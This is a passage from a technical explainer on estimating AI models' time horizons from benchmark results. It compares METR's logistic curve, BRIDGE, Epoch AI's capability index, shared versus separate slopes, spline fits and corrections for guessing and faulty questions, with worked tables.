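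If g is the gap between the two fields, legal tasks follow the line ln t = c + kb − g. A model's true time horizon in law is then e^(c + kθ − g), but BRIDGE gives e^(c + kθ), which is too long by a factor of e^g. The successes and failures depend only on a, θ and b, so they contain no information about g, even if more models or untimed legal tasks are added.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless report somewhat different time horizons for the best models on each benchmark:

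| Benchmark | Average slope a | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite | 3.92 | 1.4 hours | 54 minutes |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.80 | 2.0 hours | 44 minutes |
| MLE-bench | 3.15 | 2.5 hours | 1.1 hours |
| GDPval | 1.10 | 1.8 hours | 20 minutes |

The fitted model allows only one 50% figure across all these fields, so the similar 50% figures are not evidence that AI is about equally good in them. The differences between them come from averaging success rates over groups of 15 neighbouring tasks with different slopes and difficulties. The 80% figures can differ between fields, because a gentler slope means an AI model needs a much easier task to reach 80%. GDPval has the gentlest slope and the shortest 80% time horizon. BRIDGE can therefore show that AI models are less consistent in one field than in another, but not that they are weaker there compared with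 people.

### Epoch AI's capability scores

Epoch AI's researchers also relate item response theory to METR's measurements, but they work with models' overall scores instead of results on individual tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They treated each benchmark as if it were one large question:

score = σ(α(C − D))

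C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The scale's zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

To express capability in time, Ho and colleagues took models that METR had already measured, fitted a line to about 60% of them and kept the rest for checking. The result, in minutes, is

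time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The line's R² was 0.85. The formula's results for three models agree fairly well with METR's, though the data used to fit the line may have included some of these models.

| Model | Capability | Time horizon from the formula | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.67 | 4.9 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 39 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours 1 minute | 2 hours 17 minutes |

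The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. Ho and colleagues say this corresponds to a doubling time of around 5 months, but their formula gives 4.1 months. Over the confidence interval for the yearly gain, the formula gives between 3.4 and 5.0 months.

Combining many benchmarks works better than using a typical single one. The median R² was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks that shared enough models with METR's data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so it predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average would. This is a concern for BRIDGE, which depends on that benchmark for most of its connection to METR's tasks, although results on individual tasks contain more information than one overall score.

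BRIDGE estimates a duration for each task, while Epoch AI's formula estimates only a time horizon for each model. The formula needs much less data because it requires only the models' overall scores. Epoch AI now updates a rescaled version of these scores as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). When the index launched, Epoch AI noted that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* applies the same idea to Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, using values read off a chart in Anthropic's documentation.

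These predictions are of the time horizon METR would measure on its own tasks, which are mostly software. Doing well in mathematics raises a model's capability score and therefore its predicted time horizon, but the result is not the model's time horizon in mathematics. As with BRIDGE, each model has a single score, and the same line converts every score to a time horizon.

A single number doesn't describe every model well. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests multimodal skills, while Gemini models tended to show the reverse. The choice of benchmarks can change which model ranks first. Epoch AI's method ranked Gemini 3 Pro first in late 2025, whereas BRIDGE, which uses hundreds of software tasks, ranked Claude Opus 4.5 higher.

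### Separate abilities for each field

A natural remedy is to give each model several abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes multidimensional versions of item response theory, which have two or more dimensions of ability and difficulty. In the simplest case, success on software tasks depends on a software ability and success on legal tasks depends on a legal one. An analyst could then find that one model is unusually good at law for its level in software.

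The analyst still couldn't express this in hours. The legal scale has no natural unit either, so a legal ability of 2 has no fixed relation to a software ability of 2. The line for software tasks therefore can't be used for the legal scale, which needs its own c and k. Drawing that line takes at least two timed legal tasks of different difficulty, and more to average out the scatter.

The problem remains for tasks that draw on several abilities. If a legal task needs both reasoning and legal knowledge, the reasoning may overlap with METR's tasks, but nobody knows how much human time the legal part adds until someone times people on tasks that require legal knowledge.

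Epoch AI scores models in individual fields without human timings. *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155, which is better at mathematics than other models with the same general score usually are. But Epoch AI sets every field's scale to the same level as the general index, and warns that the scores therefore can't show whether mathematics has improved at the same rate as AI in general. For the same reason, they can't reveal a weakness that all models share.

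Testing people on the same tasks would reveal some weaknesses that the models share. If skilled lawyers solve 90% of a set of legal tasks and the best model solves 30%, the model is clearly behind. But these success rates don't show how long the lawyers took, which could have been ten minutes per task or ten hours.

Untimed tasks in a new field become useful once an analyst has timed some others there, because they help to establish each model's ability in the field. The timings then only have to locate the line. If k is the same as in software and the scatter is as large as the factor of 4.3 estimated for METR's tasks, 17 timed tasks would be enough to estimate the gap between the fields to within a factor of 2 either way, with 95% confidence. Estimating it to within a factor of 1.5 would take about 50.

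## Whether success falls steadily as human duration rises

METR's curve depends on two assumptions: that every doubling of human duration makes a task harder by the same amount, and that one number, the slope, describes how much harder. Analysts who apply the curve to another field make the same assumptions. METR and several outside statisticians tested these assumptions in 2026, mostly on METR's own software tasks.

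### The size of the slope

Each doubling of human duration divides a model's odds of success by 2^β. METR publishes time horizons at both 50% and 80% success, and anyone can work out β from the two. The odds are 1 at the 50% time horizon and 4 at the 80% one, so

4 = (h50/h80)^β

and therefore

β = ln 4 / ln(h50/h80)

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon | Slope | Each doubling divides the odds by |
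|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.81 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | About 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.60 | 1.5 |

GPT-5's figures come from METR's report on the model, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 follows from METR's March 2026 note, where correcting for noisy durations raises it by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

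The two slopes aren't strictly comparable. GPT-5's comes from METR's original task suite and was estimated before March 3, 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its fitting program. The program had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow, so GPT-5's true slope is probably slightly above 0.81. The mistake doesn't affect the slope for Opus 4.6, which also barely changes without the public tasks that affected the model's time horizon so much. Excluding those tasks gives a slope of 0.65 and an 80% time horizon of about 51 minutes.

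Opus 4.6's curve has a slope of 0.6, so its chance of success falls very slowly as tasks get longer. Going from an 80% chance to a 20% chance takes a hundredfold increase in duration, from 1 hour 10 minutes to about 123 hours. METR's longest tasks at the time took 30 hours, and the curve still gives Opus 4.6 a 37% chance on those, so nearly all of the curve below 50% is extrapolation.

### How failures on easy tasks flatten the curve

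Models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and a few such failures can change the whole curve. For a model with a 12-hour time horizon, a curve with a slope of 1 predicts one failure in about 720 attempts at one-minute tasks, while a slope of 0.6 predicts one in about 50. A model that fails one trivial task in 50 therefore gets a shallow slope. Because the same slope applies to long tasks, it also raises the predicted success on very long ones and pushes the 50% time horizon up.

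METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success. The 80% time horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. It fell even though the results were strictly better, because the slope rose to about 1. Among the models METR checked, only Opus 4.6 had a large drop in its 50% time horizon, probably because it was the closest to the end of the task suite.

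METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even the easiest tasks carry some risk of failure. METR chose 0.995 because people seem to fail about one trivial task in 100 to 200. Others use a curve that levels off more slowly, give large errors less weight, or follow the observed success rates without any formula.

For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. They mostly lowered recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and many raised the 80% horizons, by up to 100%. Older models' horizons generally changed less. The table shows four of the fits for Opus 4.6. The last three rows are calculated from percentages in METR's note.

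| Curve | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's usual curve | 12.0 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| The same, with success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| Weibull curve, borrowed from survival statistics | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| METR's curve with one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 1 hour 36 minutes |

These differences are small compared with the model's margin of error of 5.3 to 66 hours. They also shrink when METR corrects for noisy durations, and all four curves then give estimates between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

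### One slope for every model

To see which curve predicts best, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and compared its predictions with the results on that family. The curve with a single slope for all models had the smallest errors on both of METR's measures. METR had started by moving each model's slope part of the way towards the average, and the predictions improved the closer it moved them. Moving the slopes all the way to the average gives every model the same slope.

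The shared slope is about 0.84, judging by the two time horizons in the last row of the table. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison on 228 tasks and 26 models, and the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

The models may still have different slopes, but 228 tasks contain too little information to estimate each one separately, so trying to do so adds more noise than information. The apparent drop from 0.81 for GPT-5 to 0.60 for Opus 4.6 may therefore mean very little. A shared slope also makes every model's 80% time horizon the same fraction of its 50% one, a little under a fifth, so the 80% figure adds no information about a model beyond the 50% one.

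### Why the slope is so gentle

Most models always solve some tasks of a given length and always fail others, as GPT-5 does on tasks of about two hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that when one model ran the same task repeatedly, the runs were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if each run succeeded independently with the probability the curve gives for the task's length.

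In the extreme case where repeated runs always agree, the slope measures only how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. A slope of 0.84 would then mean that half of all one-hour tasks are as hard for models as typical tasks of between 16 minutes and 3 hours 42 minutes, and that the other half are easier or harder than that. The same models would produce a steeper curve on a suite where tasks of equal length varied less in difficulty.

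Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modelled this variation using a Bayesian form of item response theory in which each task's difficulty depends partly on its duration and partly on chance. An 80% time horizon can then mean two things. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of success on a randomly chosen task of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because very hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than very easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported about 15 minutes.

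Moss first concluded that METR's 80% time horizons were typical horizons and about ten times too long for practical purposes. METR staff objected that their curve already reflects much of the variation because it is fitted to easy and hard tasks together. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's figures were typical horizons. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got marginal 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's were so short because Moss's model treated guessed durations like timed ones, which makes tasks of equal length look more varied than they are. By the statistician's count, only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human timings.

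This dispute affects the 50% time horizon much less, because the typical and marginal definitions agree at that level. An analyst with no human timings should be very cautious about quoting an 80% time horizon.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian also tested whether difficulty rises in a straight line. They kept one slope for all models but replaced the logarithm of human duration with a spline, a flexible curve that the data can bend. In their version,

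ln(odds of success) = α − βf(t)

where α is a model's ability and f(t) is the difficulty of a typical task of duration t. The only restriction on the shape of f is that it can't go down as t rises. METR's curve is the special case in which f is a straight line in the logarithm of t.

The fitted spline was close to a straight line for most durations but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Tasks in that range still varied in difficulty, but human duration did little to predict which were hard for models.

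In Nguyen and Fithian's comparison, the spline predicted success on held-out task families better than the straight line did on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from six models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual models the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For the strongest models, the spline and the straight line were almost the same. Moss also looked at the relationship between success and human duration, and saw a lot of scatter but little bend. Nguyen and Fithian's evidence is better because they compared predictions on tasks not used to fit the curves.

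If success barely falls over some range of durations, doublings of a time horizon are not equal steps in ability. Suppose each doubling of duration adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds only 0.2 units. A model starts with a time horizon of 1 minute and gains one unit of ability at each release. Its time horizon rises to 2 minutes, then 35, then 70. The jump from 2 to 35 minutes is more than four doublings and looks like a breakthrough, although the model improved by the same amount at each release. On the real data, Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

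METR's chart is less distorted than this suggests. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of the models' abilities, once put on METR's scale, matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected time horizons did. METR's method apparently ends up measuring ability because it forces a straight line through the data. Equal steps on the chart may therefore be roughly equal steps in ability, but a model plotted at 10 minutes doesn't necessarily succeed half the time on 10-minute tasks.

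The flat stretch is more of a problem for benchmarks that have few tasks outside it. About nine in ten SWE-bench Verified tasks are labeled as taking under an hour. If difficulty is as flat in that range as it is in METR's suite, a small change in a model's score could move its estimated time horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

Nobody knows the shape of the curve for tasks longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for longer tasks, and their data don't include the longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update. Some tasks in that update call for judgment, at which models are weaker. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Difficulty could rise faster with duration than it has so far if long tasks tend to need more of this judgment, or it could level off again if they mostly consist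 of more routine work.

### Growth curves that fit equally well

The same uncertainty affects forecasts. Moss fitted four patterns of growth in ability to METR's data up to GPT-5.2: a straight line (steady exponential growth in time horizons), two that can accelerate, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but they give very different dates for when the 50% time horizon will reach a given length.

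| Growth in ability | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The pattern that levels off almost never reaches either length. Moss also tried a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date, but the data did not constrain that date. Moss acknowledges that the intervals are too narrow, because the model treats every human duration as exactly known.

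The straight line implies a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The doubling time reported after METR's November 2026 update is slightly shorter, at 3.6 months, which favours the accelerating patterns. But the new suite contains different tasks, and changing the tasks can change the trend by itself. When METR moved from its original suite to Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which METR attributes to a slightly different mix of difficulty.

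If time horizons start growing faster, the cause is therefore ambiguous. Models may have begun to improve faster, or they may have kept improving at the same pace and reached a range of durations where longer tasks are hardly any harder.

### Slopes in other fields

METR's test of the shared slope used software tasks to predict results on other software tasks, so it can't show whether the slope is the same for mathematics or law. If every model had a slope of 0.8 in software and 1.5 in mathematics, a shared slope would do best on the test in both fields, but using 0.8 for mathematics would still be wrong.

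Mathematics seems to be such a case. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, fitted METR's curve to 50 problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematics and programming. The site records how long each user takes to submit a correct answer after a problem appears, and they used the geometric mean of the five fastest times as the human duration. The two time horizons they give for each model imply slopes of about 1.6 for GPT-5 and 1.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly twice those on METR's suite. The 17 models in their table without extra problem-solving software all have slopes of about 1.2 or more, with a median of 1.9.

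The slopes of the strongest models are uncertain, since only three or four problems took people longer than those models' 50% time horizons. The slopes also depend on how many of the fastest solvers are counted. Counting between one and fifty gives slopes of 1.2 to 1.7 for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 to 1.2 for GPT-5.4. With fifty solvers, many of the times probably include hours or days before the person started the problem, so the low end for GPT-5.4 is the least reliable.

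The curves may be steeper because Project Euler problems resemble one another much more than METR's tasks do. The answer to each problem is a single number, which the solver finds with some mathematics and a program, whereas METR's suite ranges from recognising a file type to training a neural network. When tasks of equal length vary less, human duration predicts success better.

Holmes and Schmitt also tried a simpler curve, in which a model has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human work. Success then halves with every additional h minutes:

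p = 2^(−t/h)

The constant-risk curve has no separate slope, so its 50% time horizon is always 3.1 times its 80% one. It fitted Project Euler moderately well. Holmes and Schmitt sorted the problems into six groups by duration, and the median R² across 22 models was 0.92, but only 0.47 for GPT-5.1. The curve fits METR's suite less well, because the ratio there is 5.5 for GPT-5 and about 10 for Opus 4.6. The choice of curve matters most for long tasks. On a task ten times as long as a model's 50% time horizon, the constant-risk curve predicts a 0.1% chance of success, while METR's curve with the shared slope of 0.84 predicts 13%.

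BRIDGE compares more fields. Liu and colleagues describe success as falling much more steeply on METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified than on MLE-bench and GDPval. Applying the slope formula to the time horizons they report gives 3.1 for METR's suite, 1.7 for MLE-bench, 1.4 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.8 for GDPval. The slope is much steeper for METR's tasks than for GDPval's professional work, but these figures don't support the claim that success falls more steeply on SWE-bench Verified than on MLE-bench. The average task slopes that Liu and colleagues estimated don't support it either.

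BRIDGE's inferred durations make the curves steeper, so none of these slopes can substitute for a slope against real human times. On METR's suite, BRIDGE's slope is several times the slope METR gets from human timings. Marking errors by GDPval's AI judge could also explain part of GDPval's gentle slope, since every mistaken pass or fail weakens the link between difficulty and success.

Comparing the same model on different kinds of task avoids some of these problems. The video slopes in this table use video length instead of human duration.

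| Model | METR's suite | Project Euler | Video questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.6 | 0.04 (*DataVista*, with subtitles) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.60 | 1.4 | No estimate |
| GPT-5.4 | No estimate | 1.2 | 0.27 (LongVideoBench) |

GPT-5's slope varies by a factor of about 40 across these three sets of tasks. When length doubles, its odds of success fall by about two-thirds on Project Euler and by less than 3% on *DataVista*. Much of that gap comes from using video length as a proxy, but an analyst without human timings can't tell how much.

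Human duration is sometimes a poor predictor of AI success too. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a low correlation between the two on video tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues found that human time weakly predicted success across a broad range of labour-market tasks. In fields like these, the slope may be close to zero, and fitting a different curve wouldn't help.

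## Recovering a horizon from a single accuracy score

Most benchmarks come with only one percentage per model, which isn't enough to determine both the time horizon and the slope, even if the analyst knows how long every task takes people. The analyst has to assume a slope and then solve for the horizon. A wrong slope causes the least error in the horizon when the tasks vary widely in length and the score is close to 50%.

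### Many curves for one score

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 5, 20 and 80 minutes, and a model solves 60% of them overall. Very different curves predict that same average:

| Slope | Time horizon | 5-minute tasks | 20-minute tasks | 80-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 minutes | 76% | 61% | 44% |
| 1 | 34 minutes | 87% | 63% | 30% |
| 2 | 30.5 minutes | 97% | 70% | 13% |

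Every other slope also fits the score when paired with the right horizon, so the score alone can't rule any of them out. Scores from more models don't help, because each model adds another unknown horizon. Even if ten models share one slope, there are ten scores and eleven unknowns.

The score must also be the share of tasks solved. On a benchmark with partial credit, an average of 60% could mean the model fully solved 60% of the tasks or earned 60% of the marks on each one. Kwa and colleagues avoid this problem by turning each result into a success or failure before they fit the curve, but a published average can't be converted this way.

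### Solving for the horizon

Once the analyst has chosen a slope β, the horizon h is the value that satisfies

average over all tasks of 1/(1 + (t/h)^β) = score

The analyst tries a horizon, predicts the model's chance of success on each task from the task's duration t, and averages the predictions. The analyst then raises the horizon if the average is below the real score and lowers it if the average is above.

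Raising the horizon h increases the predicted chance of success on every task, so the average of those chances also rises, from nearly 0% when h is very small to nearly 100% when h is very large. Exactly one value of h therefore matches any given score in between.

Bisection is a simple way to find that point. The analyst starts with one horizon that is too short and one that is too long, tries the geometric mean of the two, and keeps whichever half of the range contains the answer. For the benchmark above, with a slope of 1, a horizon of 20 minutes predicts 50% and one of 80 minutes predicts 75%. The search for 60% then goes like this:

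| Horizon tried | Predicted score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 63.0% | Too long |
| 28.3 minutes | 56.6% | Too short |
| 33.6 minutes | 59.8% | Too short |
| 36.7 minutes | 61.4% | Too long |
| 35.1 minutes | 60.6% | Too long |
| 34.4 minutes | 60.2% | Too long |

After six tries, the answer must lie between 33.6 and 34.4 minutes. Even with a starting range of one second to ten years, eleven tries would find the answer to within 1%.

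Matching the average also gives the best-fitting curve for that slope. The derivative of the log-probability of the model's results with respect to ln h is β times the difference between the number of tasks it solved and the number the curve predicts. At the best fit this derivative is zero, so the two numbers are equal. With a fixed slope, per-task results would therefore give the same horizon as the overall score, as in the AIME example. METR's own fit would differ slightly because it gives less weight to tasks from large families. The version with one common slope is the Rasch model from item response theory, and Nguyen and Fithian describe their preferred model of METR's data as a kind of Rasch model.

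The analyst needs only one more number to fit the slope as well: the geometric mean duration of the tasks the model solved. In the example, this mean would be about 16 minutes if the slope were 0.5, 13 minutes if it were 1 and 10 minutes if it were 2. Anyone with the per-task results and the durations could calculate the mean and publish it next to the score.

### When every task takes the same time

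If all the tasks have the same duration t, no search is necessary:

h = t × (score/(1 − score))^(1/β)

If every task on a benchmark takes people 20 minutes and a model scores 80%, its odds of success are 4 to 1. The table gives the model's horizon for three slopes, all within the range that analysts have found on different kinds of tasks. The last column assumes that the best score a year earlier was 50%, which means the horizon then was 20 minutes whatever the slope.

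| Assumed slope | Time horizon at 80% | Doublings in the year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 34 hours | 6.7 | 1.8 months |
| 0.6 | 202 minutes | 3.3 | 3.6 months |
| 1.2 | 63 minutes | 1.7 | 7.2 months |

The same score could therefore mean that the model has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans an hour, or tasks that take them most of a working week.

The effect of a wrong slope follows from the odds. The true and the assumed curves must both match the model's score on tasks of length t, so

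(h_true/t)^β_true = (h_estimated/t)^β_assumed

Taking logarithms gives

ln(h_estimated/t) = (β_true/β_assumed) × ln(h_true/t)

Assuming the wrong slope multiplies the logarithmic distance between the horizon and the task length by the true slope divided by the assumed slope. If the true slope is 1.2, the model's horizon is 63 minutes, or 3.2 times the task length. An analyst who assumes a slope of 0.6 doubles the logarithmic distance, which squares the ratio, and estimates a horizon of 10 times the task length.

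For scores below 50%, the error goes the other way. A model that scores 20% has a horizon of 6.3 minutes if the slope is 1.2, but 2 minutes if it is 0.6. Assuming too gentle a slope therefore overestimates the horizons of strong models and underestimates those of weak ones, which exaggerates the progress between them.

The estimated doubling time is in fact proportional to the assumed slope, because the number of doublings between two scores is

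doublings = log₂(factor by which the odds rose)/β

This formula no longer contains the task length. At least for measuring growth, an analyst's time is better spent estimating the slope than refining the durations of such a benchmark and then picking a slope by convention.

The formula also implies that steady progress can look like a slowdown in the raw scores. If the odds quadruple every year, a score of 50% becomes 80%, then 94%, then 98.5%. The yearly gain shrinks from 30 points to less than 5, while the horizon keeps doubling at the same pace.

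### Guesses and faulty questions

On a multiple-choice test, a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. If it guesses whenever it can't work out the answer, and g is the chance that a guess is right, its real success rate is

p = (score − g)/(1 − g)

With four options, g is 25%, so a score of 80% means the model worked out about 73% of the answers. Correcting for guessing lowers its odds of success from 4 to 2.75. If the questions take people 20 minutes each, the horizon drops from 202 minutes to 108 with a slope of 0.6, and from 34 hours to under 10 with a slope of 0.3.

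If all questions have the same number of options, the analyst can correct the overall score for guessing, then solve for the horizon as before. With four options, the model would score 62.5% on tasks as long as its horizon, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Ho and colleagues likewise note that their curve's midpoint is 50% only if scores can range from 0% to 100%.

Correcting for guessing lowers the estimated horizon but makes it grow faster. On a four-option test, a rise from 50% to 80% becomes a rise from 33% to 73% after the correction, so the odds grow 5.5-fold instead of fourfold. With a slope of 0.6, the doubling time falls from 3.6 months to 2.9.

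The chance of a lucky guess is often higher than one in four, since a model may rule out some of the options. If it can always eliminate two of them, g is 50%, the real success rate is 60%, and a slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of only 39 minutes. A score below the assumed g gives a negative success rate, from which no horizon can be calculated.

Faulty questions have the opposite effect. If 5% of the questions have a wrong answer key, even a perfect model can't score above 95%. Writing c for the highest possible score, the correction becomes

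p = (score − g)/(c − g)

Without guessing, a model that scores 80% has then answered 84% of the sound questions correctly, and its estimated horizon rises from 202 minutes to about 326 minutes. Few benchmark developers know c accurately, but they can estimate it by checking a sample of the questions that every model gets wrong.

### When task lengths vary widely

The slope matters less when task durations vary widely. A commenter on the post *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) explained that if task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the analyst can sort the tasks from shortest to longest and go up the list by a percentage equal to the model's score. The length of the task at that point is nearly the same as the 50% time horizon.

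For tasks spread evenly from 1 minute to 16 hours, the rule is

h ≈ 1 minute × 960^score

where 960 is the ratio of the longest task to the shortest. A score of 60% gives 62 minutes. This treats the model as solving everything shorter than its horizon and nothing longer. A real model fails some of the shorter tasks and solves some of the longer ones, but the two kinds of exception roughly cancel because there are equally many tasks on either side.

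They stop cancelling when part of the curve lies beyond the last task, either because the curve is too gentle or because the horizon is too close to the end of the range. The table compares this benchmark with the one whose tasks all take 20 minutes. The last column gives the limit as the slope becomes extremely steep.

| Tasks and score | Slope 0.3 | Slope 0.6 | Slope 1.2 | Steepest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
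| All 20 minutes, 60% | 77 minutes | 39 minutes | 28 minutes | 20 minutes |
| All 20 minutes, 80% | 34 hours | 3.4 hours | 63 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1 minute to 16 hours, 60% | 134 minutes | 76 minutes | 63 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 1 minute to 16 hours, 80% | 74 hours | 10 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.1 hours |

On the wide benchmark, a score of 60% gives a horizon of about an hour for any slope of 0.6 or more. A slope of 0.3 doubles the horizon, because the curve is then so gentle that the success rate falls from 80% to 20% only over a 10,000-fold range of durations. Some of the stability comes from the lower score. Even when all tasks take 20 minutes, a wrong slope causes much less error at a score of 60% than at 80%, because 60% is closer to the 50% point, where the slope makes no difference.

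Growth estimates from the wide benchmark also depend less on the slope. If the score on it rises from 50% to 80% in a year, the doubling time is 2.8 months with a slope of 0.6 and 3.7 months with a slope of 1.2. On the 20-minute benchmark, the same change of slope makes the doubling time twice as long.

METR's suite is even wider. In the post, shash42 tried to recover METR's time horizons using only overall scores, the suite's task lengths and a constant slope of 0.7, and got the same exponential trend. (The post doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. If it is 2, the slope would be about 1 in natural logarithms, but the difference hardly matters on such a wide suite.) To shash42, this suggested that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from assuming a logistic curve.

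A METR employee replied that the curve doesn't cause the exponential growth, since a crude straight-line fit also produced it. The employee attributed the trend mainly to the tasks being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores on them rising at a roughly steady rate. That seems right, and it means that the choice of tasks determines how many percentage points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. On the benchmark that runs from 1 minute to 16 hours, one doubling corresponds to ten points.

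Another commenter objected that this conversion turns small differences in accuracy into large differences in time horizon. By the commenter's figures, o3 scored 66% on METR's tasks, GPT-5 scored 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%, yet Opus 4.5's time horizon was about three times o3's and twice GPT-5's. The percentile rule gives nearly the same ratios. METR's tasks range from 1 second to 30 hours, or almost 17 doublings, so the nine-point gap between Opus 4.5 and o3 should multiply the horizon by 2.8, and the five-point gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 should multiply it by 1.8.

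The rule does worse on the horizon itself. It puts Opus 4.5 at 1 hour 39 minutes, while METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes. Either METR's tasks aren't spread evenly enough for the rule to work, or the quoted scores weight them differently. An analyst who has the list of task durations should use it instead of assuming an even spread.

When a benchmark's tasks span a wide range of durations, the estimate depends less on the slope and more on the durations themselves. If the longest tasks really take 4 hours instead of 16, and the rest are still spread evenly, a score of 60% implies a horizon of 27 minutes instead of 62, and ten percentage points of accuracy correspond to only 0.8 doublings of the horizon.

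A benchmark with a narrow range of task lengths also makes it hard to tell whether length matters at all. In the same discussion, a commenter removed the very short SWAA tasks from METR's data. Models' average success still fell by 7 or 8 points per doubling of task length, but the share of the variation that length explained dropped from 83% to 51%. A METR author gave the extreme example of a benchmark made up only of 47-minute tasks, where length would explain none of the variation even if it predicted success very well elsewhere. METR built SWAA partly to widen the range of task lengths.

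The same author acknowledged that many benchmarks in other fields cover a narrower range than METR's suite. A wrong slope causes the largest errors on those narrower benchmarks.

### What scores by difficulty band add

Some developers publish separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks. With two bands of known duration, the slope is

β = ln(odds on short tasks/odds on long tasks)/ln(long duration/short duration)

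In the first example, a model that solves 87% of the 5-minute tasks and 30% of the 80-minute ones has a slope of 1, which rules out the other two curves in the table. With 50 independent tasks in each band, the standard error of that slope is about 0.19.

The bands need to be far apart in task length. With tasks of 20 and 40 minutes, the slope's standard error would be about 0.6, and the true slope could be anything from zero to about 2. Pooling several models helps, especially since a slope shared by all models predicted METR's held-out results better than separate slopes did.

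With three or more bands, the analyst can also check whether a logistic curve fits. *How to game the METR plot* points out a poor fit in METR's data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 60% of the tasks that take 1 to 2 hours and none of those that take 2 to 4. METR's fitted curve put the model's horizon at 59 minutes, in a range where it was still succeeding more than half the time. Only six tasks fell in the longer band, and shash42 noted that most came from hacking contests, which test a skill that developers may have avoided training. The drop may therefore reflect the subject of those six tasks more than their length.

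Differences between sources can cause the same problem. Kwa and colleagues saw a jump in success rates at about one minute, where their suite switches from SWAA to HCAST tasks. An analyst with band scores can notice such a jump and ask what else changed, but the jump isn't visible in the overall score.

Band scores can also show failures that have little to do with duration. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents operate computer software, groups its tasks by how long a skilled user would need. In the longest group, 76% of tasks were hard for agents, compared with 57% in the middle group and 44% in the shortest.

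If the remaining tasks count as successes, the odds of success fall fourfold from the shortest group to the longest. The slope would then be about 0.6 if the long tasks take ten times as long as the short ones, or 0.36 if they take fifty times as long. But agents struggled with nearly half of the easy tasks too, which *OSWorld 2.0* attributes to the demands of reading the screen and interacting with it. Those demands may not shrink as tasks get shorter, in which case success would level off well below 100%, and an analyst fitting the usual curve would mistake a problem with perception for a short time horizon.

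### Scores near 0% or 100%

As a score approaches either end of the scale, the estimated horizon becomes extremely sensitive to both chance and the assumed slope. For n tasks of equal length, one standard error changes the horizon by a factor of

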